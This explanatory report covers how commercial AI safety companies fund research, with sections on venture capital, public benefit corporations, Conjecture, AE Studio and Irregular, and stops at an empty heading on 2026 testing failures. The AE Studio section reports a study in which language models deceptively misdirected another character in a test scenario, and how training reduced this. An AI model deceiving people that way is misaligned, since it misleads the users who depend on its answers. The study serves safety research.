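# Commercial AI safety companies: how they fund research and train new researchers

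## What a commercial AI safety company is and where its money comes from

A commercial AI safety company is a for-profit company whose stated purpose includes reducing the risks of artificial intelligence, and which does or funds research for that purpose. Some of these risks are familiar, such as a customer-service chatbot being tricked into revealing private data. Others involve much more capable systems that might act against their developers' wishes. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, while interpretability researchers study how the processes inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Universities, charities and the large AI developers also employ these researchers.

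The companies that fit this description differ in their businesses and origins. Goodfire builds its business on interpretability. AE Studio sells services to other firms and spends part of the proceeds on research. Apollo Research and Luthien began as nonprofits and later became companies.

Most of the legal and financial models are recent. Delaware, where American startups typically incorporate, created the public benefit corporation (PBC) on 1 August 2013, according to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*. A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. According to Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), OpenAI started as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015 and in March 2019 announced a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. Conjecture and several other alignment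 startups appeared around 2022. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a PBC controlled by the nonprofit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) describes the change as meant to appeal more to investors.

### Neighbouring kinds of organisation

A nonprofit research organisation has no owners and relies mainly on grants and donations. Some nonprofits also charge for their work, so charging does not make an organisation a company. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, because a share is a claim on profits and a nonprofit may not distribute profits.

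A safety team inside a large AI developer may do the same research as an independent company, but its budget comes from the parent, and its staff answer to the managers who also decide when to release the next model. The parent's legal form is a poor guide to how such a team fares. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates the large developers on safety, lists Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as plain for-profit companies and OpenAI's business arm as a PBC. Anthropic, also a PBC, would meet the wording of the definition above, but it fits better with the developers because its product is frontier models. The same goes for Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024 and which describes itself on its website as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

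A safety company is harder to distinguish from an ordinary AI security vendor. Alice, Noam Schwartz's firm, attacks AI models on behalf of their developers to find weaknesses, which the industry calls red-teaming. Its clients include Anthropic, Google and Cohere, and Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, reported in August that Alice had raised $140 million in a round led by the investor Apax Digital. A safety company may sell exactly the same service. It differs in its declared purpose, which any vendor could adopt for free, and in doing research that no customer has ordered. That research costs money, and an outsider can look for it in the company's publications.

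### Four sources of money

A grant is money from a foundation, a donor or a government for work that the funder wants done. The funder takes no shares and does not ask for the money back, but it expects the work, an account of the spending and, before the next grant, a persuasive case that the work mattered. Mawby and Landes (2026) argue in *AI Safety Needs Startups* that few grantmakers support AI safety, so an organisation depends on the shifting views of a handful of people. They add that it can carry on for years by convincing grantmakers and fellow researchers, without ever proving its worth to anyone who would use the results. Both have a stake in the matter, since Landes works for BlueDot, a training organisation that runs an incubator for founders, and Mawby is building an AI safety company. Dependence on a few funders is still a real problem, but a startup with one dominant investor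 is not much better off.

A company that sells shares gives up part of its ownership for money it never has to repay. Each sale of new shares is a funding round, and the early rounds are called seed, Series A and Series B. The typical buyer is a venture capital fund, which invests in many young companies and expects most of them to fail. A few very large successes have to cover the losses, a pattern that Weiss and others call "power law" economics.

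The shares that such a fund buys usually carry a liquidation preference. When the company is sold, the fund can take a fixed sum, typically its original investment, before founders and employees receive anything. If the price is high enough, the fund takes its percentage of the whole instead. Venture investors also negotiate vetoes over certain decisions and a say in when the company is sold. As Weiss explains, they want to be able to block a sale at a low price, and to force one when a company is doing poorly so that they can put the money to better use elsewhere. Employees often hold shares as well, which helps a startup hire good people at below-market salaries, while a nonprofit has no equivalent to offer.

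Venture capital for AI far exceeds grant money. Mawby and Landes put it at about $190 billion in 2025, and note that one startup, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. Investors also don't always insist on early sales. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026) cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new AI laboratories that had raised a total of $23 billion, although fewer than 35 percent had a commercial offering. Safe Superintelligence reportedly accounted for $8 billion of that total. But these investors were betting on laboratories that hope to build far more capable AI, so a company that proposes to test other people's models, or to study why they misbehave, cannot count on investors being as patient.

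Some shareholders want more than a financial return. Weiss observes that large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to technology and staff. If the startup's business is examining AI models, such an investor may have an interest in the findings.

Customers are the third source of money, and they expect a product or service that works. Apart's *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, a post from a group that has run hackathons for would-be founders, lists four areas for business: making deployed AI reliable and publicly beneficial, interpreting and monitoring AI systems, aligning models with what their users intend, and using AI to protect against future AI risks. Mawby and Landes value revenue partly as a reality check, since a company finds out fairly quickly if nobody buys its product. They also concede that markets are terrible at pricing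 safety. This limits the argument because customers pay to solve their own problems, so their purchases are good evidence of what hurts them but rather poor evidence of dangers that would fall mainly on other people.

Finally, a company can pay for research with profits from another part of its business, which is called cross-subsidy. The owner does not need a grantmaker's approval or have to show that the research will ever sell. But the research budget rises and falls with a business that may have nothing to do with AI safety, and it lasts only as long as the owner stays interested. Selling shares complicates this, because the new shareholders have a claim on the same profits.

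### Two illustrations

The figures that follow are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a company has 10 million dollars in the bank and spends 5 million a year. Its runway, the time until the cash runs out at the current rate of net spending, is 10 / 5 = 2 years. If the company also sells a product that earns a gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of supplying customers) of 1.5 million a year, its net spending falls to 3.5 million a year and its runway grows to 10 / 3.5, or about 2.9 years.

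The ten extra months are useful. The forum post *There should be more alignment-driven startups* says that people in this field raise too little money too late, and then spend time on fundraising that they had meant to spend on alignment. But the company now spends some of its 5 million a year on developing and selling the product. If that share is a fifth, the company spends 4 million a year on research for 2.86 years, or 11.4 million in total, compared with 10 million if it had never sold anything. At 30 percent the gain disappears, and above that the company does less research over its lifetime than it would have without a product, even though it survives longer.

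For the second illustration, suppose that an investor pays 5 million for 10 percent of the company, which values the whole at 50 million. Later funding rounds create new shares, and the investor's portion shrinks to 7 percent; investors call this dilution. The investor wants ten times the money back, or 50 million. Seven percent of the eventual sale price must therefore equal 50 million:

50 million / 0.07 ≈ 714 million.

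For an investor to make ten times the money, the company has to become worth about fourteen times what it was worth when the investor bought in. A fund that makes ten such investments and loses everything on nine of them needs a tenfold return on the last one to break even. Even an investor who would settle for five times the money needs a sale at about 357 million.

Suppose founders who wanted to stay small and do research employ thirty people, cover their costs with customer revenue, and publish good work year after year. The company is fulfilling its purpose and could go on indefinitely, but for the fund it is close to a failure. If a buyer offered 40 million, the investor's 7 percent would be worth 2.8 million. Leaving aside other investors' preferences, the investor would instead use its liquidation preference to recover its original 5 million, and would make no profit.

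The investor therefore has a strong incentive to push for a product with a larger market and for fewer researchers on questions customers aren't asking. This can lead to mission drift, the gradual movement of an organisation's work towards what its funders or customers pay for, even if everyone acts in good faith. The company also faces time pressure. For 2011 to 2023, Weiss gives an average time from a startup's first venture investment to its exit of roughly five to six years for acquisitions and five to eight years for public offerings. A founder who does not want to run a 714-million-dollar company would do better to decide that before the first round and seek funding from grants, services or another line of business instead.

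OpenAI's early backers agreed to a ceiling on their returns, but Weiss doubts that many investors would, since a capped success cannot pay for a fund's failures. A ceiling can also turn an investor against safety work. In Weiss's example, two shareholders own equal halves of a company worth 100 million, and one of them may never receive more than 50 million. The managers propose a safety feature that has an even chance of raising the company's value to 120 million or lowering it to 90 million. The uncapped shareholder would end up with 60 million or 45 million, an expected gain of 2.5 million. The capped one would end up with 50 million or 45 million, an expected loss of 2.5 million, and so has a financial reason to vote no. The example depends on the ceiling being close to the payout that the shareholder already expects. The two would agree if the ceiling were very high, but then it would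 have no practical effect.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Registering as a PBC changes what a company's directors may take into account, but not how investors calculate their returns. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit, which may be scientific, technological, artistic or religious, among other kinds. In running the company, the directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. At least every two years, they must send stockholders a statement of their objectives for the benefit, their standards for measuring progress, factual information about that progress, and an assessment of how well the company has done. They need not publish the statement or have an outsider certify it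 unless the charter or bylaws require it.

The Delaware Code requires directors to balance these interests but does not set how much weight each one gets, which leaves directors wide discretion. A director's decision meets the requirement if it is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board would probably pass that test whether it closed its research group to save cash or refused a lucrative contract for conflicting with the charter.

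Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and only if they together hold at least 2 percent of the shares. (For a company on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less.) The investor with 7 percent in the illustration could sue alone, but an employee with half a percent would need to join other stockholders. Members of the public whom the charter is meant to benefit cannot sue, because the directors owe them no duty on that account. Enforcement is left to founders and investors, and according to Weiss, nobody has ever reported such a suit in Delaware.

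Weiss goes further and argues that the PBC form adds little to an ordinary corporation, whose directors may also spend money on safety if they believe that unsafe AI is bad for business in the long run. Courts rarely second-guess them. This seems right for everyday decisions but less so for a sale. When the directors of an ordinary corporation are about to sell it for cash, its stockholders will have no stake in its future, and, as Weiss acknowledges in a footnote, the directors should generally stop weighing other people's interests against the stockholders'. The PBC subchapter contains no such exception, so on its face it would let a board choose a lower bid from a buyer who would continue the research. That may be the most useful thing about the form for a safety company with venture investors, although an investor with a contractual veto could still stop the deal.

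Investors have little experience with PBCs. Weiss cites a count of 707 investments in Delaware PBCs from 2013 to 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture capital investments overall. A company can also give up the status. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became a benefit corporation under Nevada's separate law in April 2023 and stopped being one in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI was still claiming the status in court a year later.

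Founders who want firmer protection have to write it into the charter or into contracts with shareholders, which ordinary corporations can also do. They can give an outsider a veto over a sale or appoint a mission director, Apollo Research's name for an independent board member with a mandate to put the company's purpose first. Weiss expects venture investors who lose control over a sale to ask for cheaper shares. In the illustration, the founders might have to sell 12 or 13 percent of the company to raise the same 5 million.

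## Conjecture and other alignment startups of 2022

Founders can also protect a company's purpose by keeping most of the votes, as the founders of Conjecture did. Conjecture, a London company, planned to raise venture capital first, spend it on alignment research, and find a product later. It began with four people in late 2021, and Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced it on 8 April 2022. Leahy and Black had helped to found EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built some of the earliest large open-source language models. Alfour had run a software firm of more than thirty people that worked on the cryptocurrency Tezos.

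### Why the founders wanted investors

In its announcement, Conjecture (2022) argued that a for-profit company that sold products could attract investment quickly and leave the founders as free as possible to expand their research. If it appealed to many investors, it could choose those who supported its mission. It could also offer researchers the security to develop an idea over several years. Its backers included Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, the investor Daniel Gross, Patrick and John Collison of the payments company Stripe, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed seven months later.

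Ian Hogarth of the venture firm Plural also backed the company. Plural gives his reasoning on an undated page: other things being equal, people would rather use safer and better aligned models, so alignment will probably become a key feature of advanced AI. This suggests that alignment research will be worth money to somebody, but not necessarily to a small company, since a large developer can use a published technique for free.

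Conjecture had no product yet. The founders thought they might sell access to useful models, interpretability tools, or a complete software product by subscription. They promised to "train and study state-of-the-art models without pushing the capabilities frontier", meaning they would not help make the most powerful models stronger. They would also keep research private by default and publish only after an internal review, to guard against infohazards, which are pieces of information that can do harm once they spread. Leahy argued that poor alignment is one limit on how useful current models are, so anyone who works on it seriously will stumble on ways to make them more capable. Because nobody can take back a published idea, he wanted staff to make a deliberate decision before sharing anything.

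The next day, *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022) opened a weekend of public questions, most of which Leahy answered. Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher, asked why the company wanted to make products when donors such as FTX seemed to have plenty of money for safety work. He was concerned that products would take up resources and might speed up the race between AI developers.

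Leahy replied that grantmakers had imposed more hurdles and conditions than the venture investors he had met. The founders had wanted tens of millions of dollars straight away, and grantmakers rarely gave that much to an unproven team with unusual ideas. FTX's grantmaking fund hadn't existed when they started. He thought venture capital was the most likely route for anyone who wanted to reach a billion dollars as fast as possible and keep control. He added that the choice depended on circumstances, and that a contract for $200 million of alignment work a year would change the company's strategy. His case rested on the speed and size of the investment. He did not use Mawby and Landes's argument that a company can learn from its revenue whether its work is useful.

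He also told one questioner that he expected the product side of the business to be "easy", because AI was advancing so fast that there were opportunities everywhere. Conjecture would spend its first few months on infrastructure and models, then build prototypes and develop whichever proved most popular. Separate teams would work on products so that alignment would not lose people to them. He said investors cared more about progress than profitability. In five years, he wanted to be able to turn a billion dollars into many research teams of three to ten people each.

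Another participant noticed that Conjecture's website called it an "artificial general intelligence company", a phrase for developers that want to build AI as capable as people at most kinds of work. Leahy conceded that the wording was overzealous. He also admitted, in adamShimi's session, that he knew of no reliable way to prove to other developers that Conjecture was not competing with them, and he asked for suggestions. This was a weakness in the promise about capabilities, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is keeping its research secret for good reasons or bad ones.

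Conjecture's founders held a large majority of the voting shares, and Leahy said they had told investors they never wanted to give up control. He held the only board seat and would have three votes if the board grew. Investors therefore could not force a sale or dictate the research, but they could still decline to put in more money, which a company without revenue eventually needs.

### Ten million dollars, 22 people and a transcription service

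In June 2023, two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They estimated that it had raised roughly 10 million dollars in 2022, mostly from investors, and understood that venture investors owned about a third of the company. If those investors supplied the whole sum at a single price, the company was worth about 30 million dollars. To return ten times their money, it would have had to sell for about 300 million, or more if their stake was diluted.

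Conjecture's staff grew from four to at least 22, and the announcement had promised salaries competitive with those of the largest technology companies. Conjecture's spending is not public, but if each person cost 250,000 dollars a year, including office space and computing, 22 people would cost 5.5 million dollars a year, and 10 million dollars would last about 1.8 years.

Conjecture was already looking for more money in August 2022, four months after Leahy had said that grants were too small and came with too many conditions. It was discussing its plans with FTX's grantmaking fund and about fifteen regrantors, people who are given a budget to distribute on a fund's behalf. According to the critics, it tried to raise a larger round from investors close to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the field's funding. The attempt largely failed. The company then returned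 to ordinary venture capital, and its hiring slowed in 2023. It is unclear how much the collapse of FTX contributed.

Conjecture's research in its first year had some lasting influence. One team worked on sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise. In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), a former employee says that he got into interpretability at Conjecture and helped to start the boom in this method, though he may overstate the influence of his own work. Another group proposed that "polytopes", the regions into which a network divides its possible internal states, are a better unit of analysis than single neurons. Two people writing under the name janus argued that a language model is best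 understood as a simulator, which can play many characters without having the goals of any of them. Conjecture also ran Refine, a programme for new researchers.

Conjecture released its first product, a consumer transcription service called Verbalize, in early 2023. The critics found it easy to use but no more powerful than free alternatives such as OpenAI's Whisper, though they knew of no detailed test. They named three established competitors and estimated that about a third of Conjecture's staff were working on products. Leahy had said that product teams would be separate from the alignment researchers. Even if they were, their salaries had to come out of the same 10 million dollars until the products brought in revenue.

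Verbalize, a transcription service, also had no obvious connection to alignment, so it could not have tested Hogarth's bet that people would pay for better aligned AI.

### Cognitive emulation

In November 2022 the company changed its research direction to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that reach their answers by steps like those a person would take. Singh describes the aim as an architecture that limits what a system can do and makes it reason in ways people can understand and control. Suppose an office wants AI to check expense claims. The usual method is to give each claim to a large model and accept its answer. If the answer is wrong, nobody can tell why. An engineer following this idea would instead write out the procedure a junior clerk follows, have the system carry it out one step at a time, and test each step separately.

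*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) gave the fullest public argument for this approach two years later. By then Leahy and Alfour were calling the result "cognitive software", meaning software for tasks that someone could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but that ordinary code cannot perform. They compare AI development to a story about Oracle's database, whose code had supposedly become so tangled that engineers ran millions of tests after changing a single line. They consider AI worse because there is no code to read and no way to test one part of a neural network on its own. They also argue that in most engineering, people who build things they don't understand soon run into failures, whereas AI developers can add data and computing power to get a more capable system without understanding it any better.

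Conjecture's account of the problem is easier to accept than its proposed solution. If a neural network carries out each step, the steps are still opaque, and the method only limits how much happens between checks. That could be very useful in an expense office, but it would help less with work that nobody can write instructions for. A competitor that skips the checks may also get results sooner. The critics thought the project was extremely ambitious, and hard to judge because Conjecture was withholding the details as potentially hazardous.

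Several interpretability researchers left after the change, including Lee Sharkey, lead author of the post on sparse autoencoders. The company told its critics that it was much more excited about the new direction, and there is no sign that a customer or investor asked for it. The change therefore doesn't look like mission drift in the usual sense, though it had much the same effect on the interpretability team.

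### The critique and the company's replies

The two critics sent Conjecture a draft and published the company's response with their text. Conjecture's executives called the draft a "hit piece" and asked the critics to rewrite it as questions. They declined to answer line by line, so several of the claims never received a specific reply. They also said that most of the draft came from confidential discussions with the regrantors. The critics replied that more than 90 percent of it was based on public information and their own impressions, and they removed a reference to one private conversation and some details of the company's growth plans.

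The two sides agreed more about the quality of the research than their tone suggests. The critics thought that Conjecture's combined public work would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, the most modest kind of publication at a machine learning conference. They complained of unstated assumptions and selective evidence, which they blamed partly on inexperience. Conjecture agreed that its output had been weak and pointed out that it had already said so publicly, but objected that the critics were judging a strategy it had abandoned. If the former employee is right about sparse autoencoders, the critics were too harsh on at least one line of work. Their complaint about evidence was still fair, because an idea can be fruitful even if the post that introduced it proved very little.

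The most personal charges concerned Leahy's trustworthiness. Citing anonymous sources, the critics reported that he had emphasized products to investors when the company's main interest was safety, and that Conjecture had overstated its standing in the field to government officials. The company replied that it could not respond to accusations when the critics had obscured the details. It added that they were using mistakes Leahy had admitted himself against him, such as overstating, as a student, how well he had reproduced an OpenAI model. Readers can't check the anonymous reports, and some who agreed with the criticism of the research found these charges unconvincing. The charge about investors should also be read alongside Conjecture's own announcement, where any prospective investor could see from April 2022 that alignment research was its primary goal.

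The critics held Leahy partly responsible for speeding up AI development, because EleutherAI had supplied people and support to Stability AI, a company that trains and releases large models. They also said he had changed his mind more than once about whether to release language models. Conjecture answered that the costs and benefits of releasing small models had been closely balanced. In its view, the real danger came from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors or the market demanded it. Conjecture had venture investors itself and so had an interest in holding this view, though it could still be true. The critics thought Conjecture had contributed far less to the AI race than OpenAI or Anthropic.

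The critics also thought that Conjecture had hired too quickly. They argued that a young company should stay small until it has found something that works, because a large team is harder to redirect and people start to defend their own projects. The published reply does not address this, though Leahy had held in 2022 that more teams could try more ideas. Later events supported the critics, as the company changed direction within a year of its launch and lost people it had only recently hired.

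Critics also objected to Conjecture's secrecy. Under its internal policy, only Leahy could see every project, which made it hard for employees to judge the company's strategy, and he could overturn the policy himself. The critics added that the company reacted defensively to private feedback. Conjecture did not address the concern about employees in its reply. The company said that it had a standing offer to debate anyone publicly, that it sometimes refused private debates because it wanted its views on record, and that its talks with the regrantors had amounted to a deeper audit than almost any other safety organisation had undergone.

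### Which objections apply to other companies

Weak research, an inexperienced team and doubts about the chief executive are reasons for caution about Conjecture. They would be just as damaging to a nonprofit, so they are very little evidence about whether a company is a good place for safety research. Secrecy also has mostly little to do with being a company, although a founder who controls the board can maintain a secrecy policy without having to persuade anyone.

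The critics' argument about profit and safety applies much more widely. If Conjecture found a product that sold well, a competitor could copy it using the best language model on the market. Conjecture would then have to either train an equally good model, adding to the race it had promised to stay out of, or rent one from a leading developer, helping to finance the companies that worried it most. Leahy had earlier answered this sort of concern by saying that AI offered room for many businesses that need not compete with one another. Verbalize gives that answer little support, because it entered a crowded market that included a free alternative. A company that sells safety testing or advice may avoid the dilemma, because customers don't choose it for the power of its model.

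The critics feared that commercial failure would push Conjecture into training ever larger models. There is no sign that it did, and by December 2024 Leahy and Alfour were attacking that way of building AI. The founders' control may have helped, since no investor could overrule them, but a shortage of money would also have kept the company from training larger models.

As a safeguard, the critics proposed "springing governance". The founders and investors would keep their financial stakes, but voting power would move to an independent board after a trigger, such as the company passing a certain valuation. This would have dealt with the risk that Conjecture became very successful while its founders answered to nobody. The more pressing problem turned out to be a shortage of customers, which the proposal would not have helped with.

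### From research to advocacy

Leahy had talked to British policymakers from early on, and after 2022 advocacy became a larger part of his public work. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, attended the first international AI Safety Summit that November, and worked with ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligence. Even the 2024 roadmap, nominally a plan for building software, devotes much of its opening to the harm done by social media algorithms and to technology companies' lobbying against a California AI bill.

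In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was drawing to a close and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director. Singh, writing that October, still calls Conjecture an alignment research startup, but mentions only its past work on cognitive emulation. Leahy's announcement is the better evidence, so Conjecture is no longer a current example of a company paying for alignment research. It is unclear whether anyone there is still finishing a project, or where the company's money came from in its last few years. The critics in 2023 knew of no funding round after the first 10 million dollars, and Verbalize had not become a commercial success by then.

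Leahy was right that investors would provide money faster than grantmakers and with fewer conditions, but he wrongly expected the product to be the easy part. The money paid for a year of fast hiring and some influential interpretability research, after which Conjecture needed customers or another funding round. Earning revenue from the start might have kept the company smaller, but it would have meant giving up the ambition that made venture capital attractive.

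### Aligned AI, Encultured AI and the companies nobody remembers

Aligned AI and Encultured AI, also founded in 2022, began from quite different ideas. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI in Oxford to work on how an AI system should extend a concept it has learned to unfamiliar situations. For example, a system trained only on daytime photographs of animals might have learned to recognise daylight instead of the animals. Andrew Critch and Nick Hay founded Encultured AI, which planned a video game in which researchers could observe how AI systems behave among human players. The company later turned to healthcare. It is not clear whether Aligned AI has found enough customers to sustain itself, or whether either company's business has ever paid for much safety research.

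These three cases do not show that the model fails, because most venture investments fail anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment startups do as well as venture investments in general and that one in five succeeds. The chance that three picked at random would all fail is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

The opposite error, generalising from successful companies, is more tempting because they are easier to find. Some new AI laboratories raised far more than Conjecture's 10 million dollars before they had a product. Singh reports that Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised 2 billion dollars at a valuation of 12 billion and has since launched a tool for customising models. Few founders have Murati's reputation, and her company is not mainly a safety company. The safety companies still hiring and publishing in 2026 are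 also those that managed to find money, so their accounts will make fundraising look easier than it was. A fair test would follow every alignment startup that raised money in 2022, including any that closed without announcing it.

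## AE Studio and Irregular: research paid for by selling services

Conjecture never found enough customers, but AE Studio and Irregular both have customers. AE Studio, a consultancy in Marina del Rey, California, builds software and machine-learning systems for clients, mostly for purposes that have little to do with AI safety, and spends part of the profit on alignment research. Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests AI models for the companies that develop them, so the work it sells is very close to its research.

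### How consulting pays for alignment research

AE Studio says it has more than 160 programmers, product designers and data scientists. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a catalogue of safety research agendas, estimates that the equivalent of 15 full-time people work on AE Studio's alignment research.

AE's profit margin is not public, so the margin used here is an assumption. At a net margin of 15 percent, a company keeps 15 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying all its costs. A researcher who costs $250,000 a year therefore needs

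250,000 / 0.15 ≈ 1.67 million dollars

of consulting revenue. The cost is realistic, since AE Studio's *Alignment Scientist/Engineer*, a job advertisement, offers a salary of $180,000 to $240,000, and benefits and computing come on top. Fifteen such researchers would cost $3.75 million and need $25 million of revenue. If the other 145 people all worked for clients, each would have to bring in about $172,000 a year, which a software consultancy can probably manage.

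The research budget can also fall much faster than the revenue that pays for it. With $25 million of revenue and $21.25 million of costs, a 10 percent fall in revenue leaves $1.25 million if costs stay the same, enough to pay for five researchers instead of fifteen. The owners could dismiss consultants or draw on savings to protect the team, but losing one large client might still harm the research more than any disappointing result. AE Studio has had at least one other source of money, as it says it sold one of its in-house startups for millions of dollars.

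The company's leaders choose the broad direction of the research, and they have changed it once without needing a grantmaker's approval. They first put the consulting profits into brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a brain to a computer, hoping that people with greater abilities would be better at solving problems such as alignment. AE Studio explained in its research agenda that they turned to alignment itself when they began to expect advanced AI to arrive sooner.

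In its job advertisement, AE promises researchers considerable autonomy within that direction and a technical team to carry out their ideas. It also says it channels its support through an AI Alignment Foundation, so a second body may influence the research.

### What the research has produced

AE looks for "neglected approaches", promising ideas that other groups have overlooked. It works with theorists who need engineers and builds prototypes to test their ideas. According to Shallow Review, it particularly wants methods with a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance or money a developer gives up to make a system safer, so a method with a negative tax would make the system both safer and more capable. Developers would have a selfish reason to adopt such a method, but it would also help them build more powerful systems.

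AE's best-known result concerns "self-other overlap", an idea borrowed from research on empathy. To deceive someone, a model has to track how its own information and goals differ from the other person's. Marc Carauleanu, Michael Vaiana, Judd Rosenblatt and colleagues at AE tried to make that difference smaller in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). They wrote pairs of prompts that were alike except that one referred to the model and the other to someone else, and trained the model to make its internal activity on the two prompts more similar.

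To test the effect, the researchers gave a model a scenario in which one room held a valuable object and another held a cheap one. In the scenario, the model and another character both wanted the valuable object, but the character did not know where it was. The model had to tell him which room to look in, and the researchers counted its answer as deceptive if it sent him to the cheap object. Training cut deceptive answers from 73.6 to 17.2 percent in a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. In two larger models, with 27 and 78 billion parameters, the rate fell from 100 percent to 9.3 and 2.7 percent, respectively. The larger models lost a little general ability, but the researchers measured no loss in the smallest.

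These are large effects, but a choice between two rooms is a very simple test of honesty. A model could learn to answer correctly here and still mislead users during a long task, where deception can take many forms. It also needs to keep some distinction between itself and other people, at least to account for users who may not have the same information. The result justifies harder tests. AE's ordinary consulting clients probably wouldn't have ordered this study, so it is a good example of the research a cross-subsidy can fund.

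The podcast The Cognitive Revolution discussed this work alongside a second AE result on self-modelling, in which networks that learned to predict their own internal activity became simpler. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists several newer topics and names Anthropic, Redwood Research, Princeton and the American defence research agency DARPA among AE's collaborators. These collaborations suggest that others take the work seriously, but they don't show how much any one project achieved.

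### AE's case for more startups

In the essay *There should be more alignment-driven startups*, people at AE Studio also urge others to found companies. They cite their own survey, in which most of the alignment researchers sampled thought the field was not on track to succeed. If so, they argue, the field needs to try more approaches, and startups are an underused way to do it. Investors may pay for expensive experiments that existing organisations hesitate to fund. Successful companies would also leave behind experienced teams, as well as founders and employees with money to invest in the next project.

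Like Mawby and Landes, the AE writers value customers as a source of feedback. If people can't tell whether they are making progress on alignment as a whole, the writers advise them to choose a smaller problem and let customers judge the solution.

They take several objections seriously. One is that safety companies will make AI more capable along the way. They answer that far more people already work on capabilities than on alignment, so the added effect would be negligible. They also report that about 70 percent of more than a hundred grant-funded researchers rejected the view that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities. That figure reflects what researchers will tolerate, not how much harm the work would do. Another objection is that customers want methods that work on today's models, and these methods may fail on stronger ones. They call this a serious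 worry, but think researchers could probably detect such a failure and use it as evidence. That is reassuring only if researchers detect the failure before anyone depends on the method.

AE stood to gain if readers agreed. The writers invited readers to apply for consulting work at AE and hoped some would later launch startups from inside the company. They also offered to tell safety-minded investors about young companies looking for money, and announced a competition with $50,000 of seed funding.

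The feedback argument doesn't fit AE's own research very well. A client's satisfaction with a new piece of software doesn't show whether AE's work on self-other overlap is any good, so customers fund the research without evaluating it. The writers hoped that alignment would eventually make up most of AE's consulting, and AE Studio says it has had some alignment clients since 2024. Irregular is a better test of the argument, because expert customers buy its safety work directly.

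### Selling tests to AI developers

Before a developer releases a model, it may hire Irregular to find out how much the model could help someone break into computer systems. Irregular builds a simulated network, gives the model a goal and records how far the model gets. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that an assignment usually involves thousands of these simulations, run on the new model and at least one other for comparison, and that it typically delivers results within 48 to 72 hours.

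A score on such tests means little unless the reader knows how hard they were, so Irregular developed SOLVE, which rates how hard it is to find and exploit software flaws. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the British government used SOLVE and that Anthropic used it to assess the cyber risks of Claude 4. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the ratings to complete operations, which also require skills such as planning, reconnaissance and deceiving people. OpenAI cites Irregular's evaluations in the system cards, or safety reports, for several of its models.

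Irregular's research and product support each other in a way that AE's do not. A better rating system improves the tests that Irregular sells, and each new test gives its researchers access to models that the public can't yet use. But customers also influence which risks it studies. Irregular says it built one of its most sophisticated scenarios around a risk that both its partners and its own staff had identified as important. Some of its work may be less closely tied to customers. In July 2026 Irregular published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model whose developer is not among its named customers, though someone else may have paid for the assessment.

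Irregular announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. A source close to the deal told TechCrunch that it valued the company at $450 million (*Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models*). In *Partnering with Irregular*, Sequoia wrote that the company was "already generating millions in revenue" and named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the laboratories it worked with. As an investor, Sequoia had an interest in presenting Irregular well, and "millions" is vague.

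A year later, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026), the company was negotiating a new round at more than three times the earlier valuation. The round was not final on 23 September, and the terms could still change. Irregular had 50 employees, so the valuation would be $30 million per employee. For investors to earn ten times their money, Irregular would have to be worth $15 billion, or more if later rounds diluted their shares.

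Testing models before release seems unlikely to produce a company of that size, because only a handful of developers build the most advanced models. These developers can also divide the work among several outside testers, including Apollo Research, which sells evaluations too. But Sequoia said Irregular would go on to protect ordinary businesses as they adopted AI.

Competitors are after the same customers. Alice and HiddenLayer announced funding rounds totalling $240 million nine days apart in August and September 2026. Alice has raised $280 million overall, and Dina found estimates of its value ranging from $700 million to nearly $1 billion. *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the money will help HiddenLayer protect businesses' AI systems while they are running, including agents that write code. These rounds show how much investors hope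 to earn from AI security in general, but they are much weaker evidence of how much anyone will pay for careful tests of unreleased models. A tester with such investors has good reason to move towards the larger security market.

### The testing failures of 2026

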